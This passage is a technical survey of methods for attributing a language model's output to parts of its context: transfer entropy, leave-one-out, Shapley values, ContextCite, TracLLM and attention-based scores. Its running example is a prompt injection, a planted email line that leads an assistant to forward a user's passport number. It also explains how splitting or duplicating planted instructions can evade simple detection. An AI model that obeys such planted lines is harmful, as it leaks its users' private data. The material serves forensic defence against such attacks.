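Here y is the next value of Y, "past" is Y's own past, and x is the past of X. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, treat the part in brackets as a separate measure, the local transfer entropy, which has a value for each observation. It is positive if x made the observed y more likely and negative if x made it less likely.

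For a language model, let y be the output and x a segment of the context, and let "rest" stand for everything else the model has read or written:

local transfer entropy = log p(y | rest, x) − log p(y | rest)

leave-one-out effect = log p(y | rest, x) − log p(y | rest, x deleted)

The first terms are identical. The second terms differ because "without x" means two different things. In transfer entropy, some segment is still there but its content is unknown, so the probability is an average over everything that might have stood in that place:

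p(y | rest) = Σ p(x′ | rest) · p(y | rest, x′)

The sum is over the possible segments x′, each weighted by how often it occurs with the same remaining context. The two scores are equal only if the investigator uses this average instead of deleting x, or if deletion happens to give the same probability.

The email example shows how far apart they can be. The probability of forwarding is 0.90 with the planted line and 0.02 without it. Assume that it is also 0.02 with any harmless line in place of the planted one.

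| Meaning of "without the planted line" | Probability of forwarding | Score of the line |
|---|---|---|
| The line is deleted | 0.02 | 3.81 nats |
| Average over inboxes, 1 in 100 with the line | 0.029 | 3.44 nats |
| Average over inboxes, half with the line | 0.46 | 0.67 nats |
| Average over inboxes, all with the line | 0.90 | 0 |

The model, the inbox and the output are the same in every row, but transfer entropy also depends on what other inboxes contain. The last row is a problem in practice because an operator's standing instructions may be the same in every logged conversation. Their transfer entropy is then zero, however strongly they shape the output.

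An investigator who wants an average can choose the alternatives, insert each one and rerun the model. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) describes such a measure, information flow, which depends on the effects of imposing values rather than observing them. The paper compares it with transfer entropy in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbors.

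The two measures disagreed even though everything in this system is visible. For influence traveling one cell to the right, the average transfer entropy was 0.193 bits, even after accounting for the other neighbor, while the information flow was 0.523 bits. Much of the row repeated a regular pattern. There, a cell's own past was enough to predict its next state, so its neighbor added almost no information, even though changing the neighbor would have changed the cell.

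An agent's notes can hide the effect of a planted line in the same way. Lizier and Prokopenko advise first using interventions, where possible, to find the causes, and then using transfer entropy to study how information moves. Interventions are nearly always possible with a language model that anyone can rerun.

### Why an average can't explain one output

Neuroscientists usually report the average transfer entropy over a whole recording. When 1 inbox in 100 contains the planted line, the average over all inboxes is only 0.03 nats, because the line is absent from the other 99. A greeting that appears in half of all inboxes and moves the probability of another action from 0.38 to 0.62 has the same average. So we can't use the average to distinguish a rare segment with a decisive effect from a common one with a modest effect, or to tell which of them affected the model in a particular inbox.

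Averaging across conversations also reintroduces confounding. If attackers usually combine an instruction with an urgent tone, both will correlate with the forwarded number. Removing the urgent phrases from one inbox and rerunning the model would show whether they mattered in that case. Many segments also occur only once, so there is no set of cases to average over.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) applies the local formula to language models. For each generated token, Bai takes the log-probability given the prompt and the earlier output, subtracts the log-probability given the earlier output alone, and sums these differences over the tokens. Bai uses these local values for generation because the model produces one particular response, whereas training concerns averages. The work is theoretical and doesn't test whether the measure can trace an output to part of a prompt.

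### A connectome of attention heads

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct application of brain mapping to language models. It uses attention heads in place of brain regions, and a large sample of varied text in place of a resting-state scan, which records a volunteer's brain activity when there is no task to do.

They calculate structural connectivity from the weights alone. Each head has one matrix, OV, that determines what it adds to the residual stream, and another, QK, that determines where it attends. A head A can influence a head B in a later layer by three routes. It can affect what B looks for (its queries), what B compares this with at each token (its keys), or the content that B copies (its values). The strength of each route is the size of a matrix product:

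queries: ‖OV(A) · QK(B)‖

keys: ‖OV(A) · QK(B)ᵀ‖

values: ‖OV(A) · OV(B)‖

The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The total is the sum of the three. It is large if A writes to the stream in directions that B reads, but it measures only capacity, and a particular input may not use the route at all.

Li and colleagues measure functional connectivity from the heads' activity. For every token, they record the length of the vector that each head adds to the stream, then correlate these lengths between heads. All heads in a layer read the same stream, which inflates the correlations, so they first remove the part of each head's signal that can be predicted from the length of the stream vector. Brain researchers make a similar correction when they remove the whole-brain signal from fMRI data.

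The main test used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, and 100,000 tokens of text. An algorithm grouped heads with correlated activity into communities, without information about what the heads do. Li and colleagues compared these communities with a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found through interventions. The circuit's 26 heads have seven roles in completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom waved to" with the right name. Normalized mutual information measures the agreement between two groupings, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

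| Grouping compared with the known circuit | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|
| Trained model, uncorrected correlations | 0.41 |
| Trained model, corrected for the shared stream | 0.37 |
| Same architecture with random weights | 0.05 |
| Trained model, roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.17 |

The recovery is real but partial, and 0.17 is a stricter baseline than 0.05. Some of the agreement may also reflect depth rather than function, which shuffling the roles doesn't control for. Heads with the same role in this circuit tend to be in neighboring layers, and correlations within a layer stayed strong even after the correction.

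Structural connectivity predicted functional connectivity poorly in GPT-2 Small. The correlation between them was −0.03 across all layers, although it reached 0.20 in the middle and late layers. The fly's wiring diagram is valuable because it rules out nearly all pairs of neurons. A language model's wiring doesn't rule out most pairs of heads in this way, because every head writes to the residual stream, which every later head can read.

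Li and colleagues describe functional connectivity as "correlational, not causal" and propose using it to generate hypotheses for interventions to test. Their map also omits the MLP layers. More fundamentally, it describes the model's general organization rather than its response to any one prompt, which limits its use for context tracing.

The size of a unit's activity also may not show how much the unit matters. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) calculated Shapley values over time for the 36 units of a small network that generated a signal. One unit hardly fluctuated but contributed a great deal to the output because later steps amplified its activity, which recording every unit would not have revealed on its own.

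### Other borrowed methods

Activity can still help identify where to intervene. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) used a method from brain research that divides the information in two signals into redundant information, which either signal provides alone, and synergistic information, which only the two together provide. The researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output while models wrote 100-token responses. Pairs of heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant.

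Switching off heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on math problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. Passive recordings helped predict the effects of an intervention, as they did with the resting monkeys.

The role of time is less clear. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar decomposition with a delay of one generated token. Such a delay suits neurons that affect one another a moment later. But in a language model, one head can affect another at the same token through the layers in between, or a token thousands of positions later through attention, and a fixed delay of one token could miss both effects.

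Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023), in *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to forecast the activity of 5 to 40 simulated neurons. The attention weights revealed the true connections between neurons as well as a standard Granger analysis did in the smaller simulated networks, and better in the larger ones. But the researchers had designed the model to keep each neuron's history separate until the final comparison. An ordinary language model mixes information from different tokens in every layer, so this result doesn't transfer to its attention weights.

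All of these experiments concern parts of a network or connections between neurons, and none traces a particular output to a sentence or message in the context. Almost no work seems to use Granger causality or transfer entropy for that purpose. Such measures might still save time when a context has thousands of segments and testing each one would take too much computation. A signal that takes little computation to get from a single run could help researchers decide which segments to remove first, but nobody appears to have tested whether transfer entropy works well for this.

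## What does removing parts of the context reveal?

Anyone who can rerun a language model can test how a segment of the context affects the model's behavior by removing it. Choosing which segments to remove is hard because each one can be kept or removed, so a context with n segments has 2^n possible versions. An inbox of 30 emails has more than a billion. Removal methods differ mainly in which versions they try and how they turn the results into attribution scores.

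Most of these methods append the original answer to each altered context and measure the probability that the model gives it, rather than generating a new answer each time. This takes only one run through the network per altered context, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. For models that don't reveal probabilities, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) generates a new answer and measures how much its wording overlaps with the original.

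### One segment at a time

For a context of n segments, leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs, one with the full context and one with each segment removed. Single-segment contribution instead gives the model the user's request and just one segment, and records the probability of the original output. This takes n short runs. In effect, leave-one-out tests whether a segment is necessary, while single-segment contribution tests whether it is sufficient.

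Leave-one-out overlooks redundant causes, such as two planted emails with the same instruction, while single-segment contribution overlooks causes that work only in combination. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One sentence in the context states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither supports the answer by itself, so single-segment contribution overlooks both.

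### Redundant and joint causes

Suppose the email assistant's inbox contains two planted lines, A and B, and the other emails have no effect. In the redundant case, each line is a complete instruction to forward the passport number. The probability of forwarding is 0.90 with either line or both, and 0.02 with neither. In the joint case, the attacker has split the instruction between two emails, so the probability is 0.90 with both lines and 0.02 otherwise.

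The Shapley value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used on their game-playing network, handles both cases. For a context that starts empty and gains one segment at a time, it is

Shapley value of X = average over all orders of [log P(Y | X and the segments before it) − log P(Y | the segments before it)]

In the redundant case, the line added first raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 and is credited with 3.81 nats, while the other line gets no credit. In the joint case, the line added second is credited with the 3.81 nats. Each line is added first in half of the orders, so its average credit is 1.90 nats in both cases.

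| Score of each line | Redundant lines | Joint lines |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 3.81 |
| Single-segment contribution (gain over neither line) | 3.81 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.90 | 1.90 |

Shapley values find the planted lines either way but don't show which case it is. For that, an investigator can calculate the interaction between the lines:

log P(Y | both) − log P(Y | only A) − log P(Y | only B) + log P(Y | neither)

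This is −3.81 for the redundant lines, whose combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and +3.81 for the joint lines, whose combined effect is larger.

Using both leave-one-out and single-segment contribution would also catch both attacks, in about 2n runs. But an attacker could plant two instructions, one split across lines A and B and the other across C and D. No single line would then be necessary or sufficient, so both methods would score all four at zero, while the Shapley value of each would be 0.95.

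Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole context, so the effect of repeated information is divided among its copies. Ten redundant lines would get 0.38 nats each, perhaps less than some harmless email. Shapley values also take many runs to compute. Even when investigators sample the orders, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, e random orders take about e × n runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to trim contexts, found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is scarce but less accurate and less robust.

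### Random removals and a linear model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs by fitting a simple model that imitates the language model's response to removals. They decide at random whether to keep each segment, run the model on what is left, and repeat this between 32 and 256 times. Each run gives a probability p for the original output. They convert this to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1 and a straight line can. Then they fit

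logit of p ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the run included segment i and 0 if it didn't, and the weight wᵢ is the segment's attribution score. The fitting method, called LASSO, minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on the sizes of the weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This makes sense because usually only a handful of segments affect a given statement. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the statement, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

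The effects of planted lines may not add up like this. If all four combinations of A and B are equally common and the fit has no penalty, each line gets a weight of 3.04 in both the redundant and the joint case. In the redundant case, the fit predicts a 0.66 probability of forwarding when only one line is present, but the true probability is 0.90. Additional copies make the problem worse, because a copy affects the output only in runs that leave out all the others. With five copies, only 1 random version in 32 omits all of them. An investigator who does 32 runs has more than a one in three chance of never drawing such a version, in which case the planted lines appear to do nothing.

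A fitted model can include interactions, but there are very many possible ones. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive credit to "never" and to "fails", although only the combination is positive. SPEX represents the output as a sum of contributions from sets of segments and assumes that only a few sets matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages sent over noisy channels, to choose which segments to remove in each run, so that the pattern of results identifies the important sets. SPEX can handle about 1,000 segments, but Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProxySPEX* that it needs roughly 20,000 runs for 100 segments.

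Butler and colleagues found that when a large set of segments has a strong interaction, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the researchers fit a collection of trees to the results of random removals and extracted the interactions from the trees. This method matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. The linear model did worse and stopped improving with more runs, while the trees kept improving.

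### Narrowing the search

TracLLM finds the K segments that contributed most to an output, where the investigator chooses K. It cuts the context into groups and repeats three steps:

1. Score every group as if it were one segment, usually with Shapley values.
2. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
3. Split each remaining group in half.

The search stops when each remaining group is a single segment. It scores at most 2K groups at a time, so the number of runs grows with K × e × log n instead of e × n.

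If two redundant lines fall into different groups, leave-one-out scores both groups at zero, and the search may discard them at the first step. Shapley values avoid this, but Wang and colleagues noticed that averaging over all the orders dilutes them, since a segment often adds nothing until its partner is present. So they average only the largest fifth of a segment's contributions. With enough orders, this gives each line in the email example the full 3.81 nats, in both the redundant and the joint case. The scores then add up to 7.61, twice the true total, so they are useful for finding lines that may have caused the behavior but not for dividing responsibility among them. Wang and colleagues also run the whole search with several scoring methods and keep each segment's highest score.

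They prove that, if K is at least the number of responsible segments, the search with Shapley values finds all of them in two idealized situations: when any one of them is enough to produce the output, and when all of them must be present. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of these situations, such as the two split instructions, or a case where the operator's warning cancels a planted line.

### Making each run cheaper

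The computation for leave-one-out grows with roughly the square of the context's length, since a context twice as long needs twice as many runs and each takes twice the work. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

- Reuse stored calculations. Removing a segment doesn't affect the model's processing of the text before it, so the software needs to recompute only what comes after. This saves about half the work in theory, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast.
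- Remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences.
- Use a small proxy model from the same family to score the large model's answer. Scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from one with 70 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
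- Use the proxy to choose a shortlist and the large model to score it. Ten sentences chosen by the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of those that mattered unusually much to the large one.

Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so tracing an answer could take a thirtieth as long as generating it. All the tests used questions about documents. A proxy might do worse with an injection that works only on the large model, because removing the injection would hardly change the proxy's scores. Testing paragraphs first also discards redundant lines if they are in different paragraphs.

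The table compares the number of runs. For TracLLM, it assumes a search for five segments with ten random orders. For AttriBoT, it assumes ten sentences per paragraph and two paragraphs going through to the second stage.

| Method | Runs for 100 segments | Runs for 1,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Single-segment contribution | 100 | 1,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 1,001 |
| Shapley values, exact | about 10^30 | about 10^301 |
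| Shapley values, ten random orders | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | more for the same accuracy, but far fewer than ten times as many |
| TracLLM | about 480 | about 780 |
| AttriBoT, paragraphs first | 32 | 122 |

In theory, leave-one-out needn't take more runs as the context grows. Liaw and colleagues fade segments out gradually instead of deleting them, and measure how the output responds to many small random fadings at once. They assume that the response is smooth enough for its higher-order terms to shrink quickly. Under that assumption, estimating every leave-one-out score to within an error of about ε takes a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε, and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better. Each run involves extra calculation and requires the model's weights. Their test had only 12 passages, and they acknowledge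 that removing each one in turn may be faster for that few.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, train a small model to predict leave-one-out scores from attention weights, which needs no extra runs once trained. They tested it on 24 models that choose among fixed answers. On 20 of them, its top-ranked passage matched evidence marked by people more often than leave-one-out's did. The two methods did about equally well where removing a single passage could change the answer, but leave-one-out did worse in other cases, such as when evidence was duplicated. However, people mark what is relevant to a question, which may not be what influenced the model.

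### How common is redundancy?

Ordinary documents also repeat information, as attackers have an obvious reason to do. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents such as company reports. In one standard test set, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that the document also stated outside the officially marked place. For financial reports, the figure was 54%.

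They then gave four models six pages that included such a copy, and hid either the marked passage or every statement of the fact. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of the questions correctly when only the marked passage was hidden, but 53% when every statement was. Depending on the model, 41 to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was hidden but not when every statement was. Each model had only 25 to 32 answers, but hiding random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of answers. ContextCite split the score among the copies in these cases. The marked passage scored about a third as much as a passage without copies, and all the copies together scored about as much as one passage without copies.

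Yuan and colleagues propose finding the copies of a fact, then hiding them all together. They had a model write down the fact, search for other passages that state it, and check each one. For three smaller models, the share of answers that survived fell from 76–86% to 32–38%, even though the search found only about half of the pages with copies. Hiding every copy shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. No combination of removals can show that when each copy is enough by itself.

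What a model learned in training can also be a redundant cause of its answer, and deleting context can't remove it. According to *SELD* (2026), models that had answered a question correctly gave the same correct answer in 18 to 22% of cases when the context no longer made the question answerable. This helps explain why leave-one-out barely separated retrieved claims from remembered ones in *Cited but Unused*. ContextCite did no better there, scoring 0.507 with 64 random removals per claim, where 0.5 is guessing. A near-zero attribution score therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored a passage, since the model may have relied on memory only after the passage was removed.

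### What else does deletion change?

Deleting a segment can break references to it, as when one email says "see my last message" and that message has been deleted. It also shortens the context and moves all the later text to earlier positions. These side effects are probably stronger in ContextCite, which removes half of the segments on average, than in leave-one-out.

Investigators can deal with some of these problems separately. To handle references, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that removes linked items together, such as a name and the pronoun that refers to it. To preserve positions, Liaw and colleagues stop every attention head in every layer from attending to the segment. They show that this is exactly equivalent to deleting the segment while all the other tokens keep their places. Blocking only the final position from attending to the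 segment would not be enough, because the tokens in between would still carry information from it.

Length matters because even irrelevant text can affect an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a model answered questions better when its context was cut to only the highest-scoring sentences. A useful control is to delete a different stretch of text of the same length, as *SELD* does, and see whether the output changes as much.

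The remaining problem is that the altered text may be unnatural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with movie-review sentences and a small instruction-tuned model, Gemma-2b. They removed or replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens, and called a result abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three ways of choosing the tokens.

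| Treatment of the chosen tokens | Share of abnormal results |
|---|---|
| Another model writes fluent replacements | 1 to 11% |
| Deletion | 20 to 81% |
| Attention to the tokens set to zero | 63 to 81% |
| Replacement with a "mask" token | 93 to 99% |
| Replacement with an "unknown" token | 97 to 100% |

Deletion did considerable harm in this test, but the supposedly neutral placeholders did more. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that mask tokens cancel a word's meaning without making the input abnormal. That is plausible for a model that learned to fill in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token with a model of that type, and notes that models trained only to predict the next token never learn to treat any token as missing information. The Gemma measurements support this second view.

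Fluent replacements look best in the table, but they don't measure the effect of removal alone. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained their replacement model to reverse the verdict of a review, so its text was natural but not neutral. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) instead averages over many likely alternatives for a word, much as transfer entropy does for a segment. This gave low scores to uninformative tokens such as punctuation, whereas replacing words with zeros often gave them high scores.

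A replacement that has to fit the surrounding text may resemble what it replaces. If an inbox contains two copies of a planted line and one is removed, the remaining copy may make another planted line the natural replacement. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a causal argument for choosing replacements independently of the remaining text, because an intervention is supposed to break the dependence between the two. But an independent replacement may not fit, and deletion can also be ungrammatical, as when "This movie is great" becomes "This movie great".

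Deletion can still be a reasonable choice. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) argues that leaving out parts of a transformer's input is more natural, and biases the results less, than using a filler value, as some other networks require. A replacement may also have effects of its own. And the figures for Gemma come from deleting up to half the words of a short text, which is much harsher than removing one complete email from an inbox, because the inbox still looks ordinary. Deletion therefore seems a sensible first test for an email, and replacing the email with a harmless one of the same length can serve as a check on the result. For a few words inside a sentence, a fluent replacement is probably better.

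## Do attention weights show which tokens mattered?

Unlike removal, reading attention weights needs no extra runs, because the model already computes them as it writes the output. Suppose a head gives the planted line about the passport a large weight just as the model issues the command to forward the number. Whether this shows that the line caused the command depends on what an attention weight measures.

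### What one head computes

A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices. The current token gets a vector called the query, q, and every token i that it can attend to gets a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. The head scores each token by comparing the query with its key, where d is the number of entries in these vectors:

sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

The softmax function turns the n scores into weights that add up to 1:

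αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head then adds a weighted sum to the current token's stream:

output = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₙfₙ

Here fᵢ is the value vᵢ after another matrix has converted it to fit the stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the sum this way to separate the weight αᵢ, which measures how strongly the head reads from token i, from the vector fᵢ, which is what the head copies from there. A small weight on a long vector can contribute more than a large weight on a short one. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

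Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this effect in BERT, an early Google language model, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's heads gave large weights to commas, periods and the special markers that separate paragraphs. But the vectors at those tokens were short, so the tokens generally contributed little. For the separator markers, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. This may explain why Clark and colleagues had earlier found that changing the weights on these markers hardly affected BERT's predictions.

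Even the product αᵢfᵢ measures only what one head adds to the residual stream. Later layers can amplify, ignore or cancel that contribution. The vector at a position also contains information from earlier tokens. A head that attends to the period after the planted line may therefore be moving information about the whole line, and a head that attends to the assistant's own notes may be moving information that originally came from the planted line.

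### Is attention an explanation?

In the 2010s, researchers often explained a model's decision by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on networks that read a text word by word and then applied a single attention layer. They ranked the words by attention weight and by how much the model's output changed when each word was left out, then compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their tasks.

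Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. One network had classified a film review as negative and given a large weight to the word "waste". They found very different weights that emphasized "was" instead and produced almost the same output. They argued that the two words couldn't both be responsible for it. Attention weights matched another measure of importance much more closely in simple networks that didn't mix information between words before the attention layer, so mixing was probably part of the problem.

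Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the rest. This nearly always changed the output at least as much as doing the same to a random weight, but the classification stayed the same in at least 84% of documents, perhaps because several sentences supported it. They also ranked words by gradients, which measure how sensitive the decision is to a tiny change in each weight. Changing the decision often took fewer removals when words were removed in this order than when they were removed in order of attention weight.

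Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that produced them and searched for alternatives one text at a time. They trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different weights, and the resulting weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then imposed each set of weights on a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.91 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights and 0.70 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful, although for one medical task the alternative weights worked equally well.

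Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention is one possible explanation among others. That is a reasonable defense of attention maps, but it doesn't help much with tracing, which requires knowing what the model would have done without a segment. They were convinced by Jain and Wallace's evidence that attention weights agree only weakly with leave-one-out results, which address that question. But the dispute concerned small classifiers with one attention layer. It left open whether a language model's many attention heads, combined in the right way, could predict the effects of removing a segment.

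### Sinks and dispersion

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so it can't ignore every token. When no token is useful, the head usually puts most of its weight on the first one, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a finding by Qiu and colleagues that a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. Adding a gate that lets a head output almost nothing reduced the average to 4.8%. In Rizwan and colleagues' own experiments with models of about a million parameters, the gate didn't have this effect, but changing the training objective removed nearly all of the sink.

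The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while no other token can alter its vector through attention, according to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025). Researchers disagree about what sinks do. They may let a head skip a step or stop information from mixing too much between tokens, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that they also encode information about the text as a whole. A model can depend heavily on a token that supplies almost none of the content. When Xiao and colleagues let the first few tokens drop out of a model's memory during a long text, its predictions collapsed, and keeping just four of them prevented this.

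Dispersion is a separate problem. The attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a token's weight falls when other high-scoring tokens are added or when the context grows. The table shows the weights in a single head for invented scores.

| Tokens in the context | Weight of each token with score 4 | Total weight of these tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One with score 4, 99 with score 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
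| Five with score 4, 95 with score 0 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| One with score 4, a sink with score 6, 98 with score 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One with score 4, 9,999 with score 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the second row, five planted lines might each contain one of the high-scoring tokens. Together they receive about twice as much attention as a single line would on its own, but each looks less than half as important. Redundant causes therefore create a similar problem for attention as for leave-one-out, though with attention each copy keeps part of its score.

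*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that a longer context must eventually dilute every attention weight. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can have a weight above exp(δ)/n. In the small model Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.7 across heads on a text of about 4,000 tokens. With the same δ, no token in a 100,000-token context could have a weight above 0.003. But δ reached 14.8 in one head, which is too high for the formula to limit the weights at that length. According to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), some alternatives to softmax give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, which prevents dilution as long as few tokens are relevant.

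Dilution can reduce a passage's real influence as well as its apparent influence. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document in a collection that answers a query. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or roughly a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. In one standard test, the model then named the right document only 0.2% of the time. Individual heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it. When the researchers sharpened the softmax for large collections and limited how many documents the middle layers could attend to, accuracy rose to 20%. Because these changes acted directly on attention, the improvement is good evidence that the diluted weights had been causing the failures.

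A fixed threshold such as "any token above 0.1" therefore won't work across contexts of different lengths. Comparing segments within one context is safer.

### Learning which heads to use

The simplest way to turn attention into an attribution score is to average a segment's weights over all layers and heads. This works for some models and fails badly for others. It can fail because it counts all heads equally, including those that attend to irrelevant text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head attended to the three field-goal distances that the model's answer mentioned, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the game report.

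Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head from the effects of removal:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's answers.
2. For each prompt, hide every token of the context with a probability of one half, and measure the probability of the original answer. Repeat this 32 times.
3. For each token and each head, record the attention that the token receives while the model writes the answer, averaged over the answer's tokens.
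4. Choose the coefficients so that the total score of the tokens left visible correlates as closely as possible with the logit of the answer's probability.

The score of a segment is then

score(segment) = sum over heads of θ(head) × attention(head, segment)

where θ is the head's coefficient and the attention is the sum over the segment's tokens. In the email example, suppose that head A gives the planted line 0.30 and the user's request 0.05, while head B gives them 0.02 and 0.40. The plain averages are 0.16 for the line and 0.23 for the request, so the request looks more important. If removals had shown that head A is informative and head B is not, AT2 might learn coefficients of 5 and 0.1. The line would then score 1.50 and the request 0.29.

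Learning the coefficients takes 64,000 runs of the model, but this has to be done only once per model. After that, scoring an answer takes less computation than a single run. In the researchers' tests, the scores predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods like ContextCite did. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand.

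Some of AT2's weaknesses come from its training data. Its scores, like ContextCite's, are meant to be added together, so they can't represent joint causes. AT2 also uses the same coefficients for every prompt, so a head that matters mainly when the model follows an injected command could get a small coefficient if the training prompts contained no injections.

### Top tokens and random subsets

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, keep the average over heads but change how they combine tokens and segments. They noticed that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often periods, and suspect that the model uses these to gather information about the sentence. Averaging over every word in the passage would dilute this signal. They also wanted to reduce the dispersion that occurs when several planted passages compete for attention. AttnTrace therefore works as follows:

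1. Pick a random 40% of the segments and put the original output after them.
2. Run the model, and for each token i in these segments calculate a(i), its attention weight averaged over all layers, all heads and all tokens of the output.
3. Score each segment by its K most attended tokens, where K is normally 5.
4. Repeat this with B random subsets, normally 30, and average the results.

In symbols, the score of segment s within one subset C is

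e(C, s) = (sum of the K largest a(i) in s) / K

For a segment with fewer than K tokens, the average covers all of them. The final score is

score(s) = (sum of e(C, s) over the subsets C that contain s) / B

Dividing by B, rather than by the number of subsets that contain the segment, adds some noise. A segment appears in 12 of the 30 subsets on average, so one that happens to appear in 15 scores a quarter higher than one that appears in 12, for the same attention.

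To explain dispersion, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the weight of any one of m tokens that could each lead the model to the output:

largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · exp(−‖q‖ · √(2m) · √(λ/d)))

‖q‖ is the length of the query, d is again the number of entries in it, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the m tokens' keys, which measures how much the keys differ. If the keys are identical, λ is zero and the bound is 1/m. Five identical tokens can therefore get at most 0.20 each, which is consistent with the 0.15 in the table. If the keys differ a lot, the bound approaches 1 and is uninformative, since attention weights can't exceed 1 anyway.

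For any fixed λ above zero, the √(2m) term eventually pushes the bound back toward 1 as m grows, so the bound doesn't prove that additional copies always lower the maximum weight. But Wang and colleagues did find experimental support for dispersion. When they replaced more and more harmless passages with planted ones, keeping the context length fixed, the largest weight on a planted token fell steadily.

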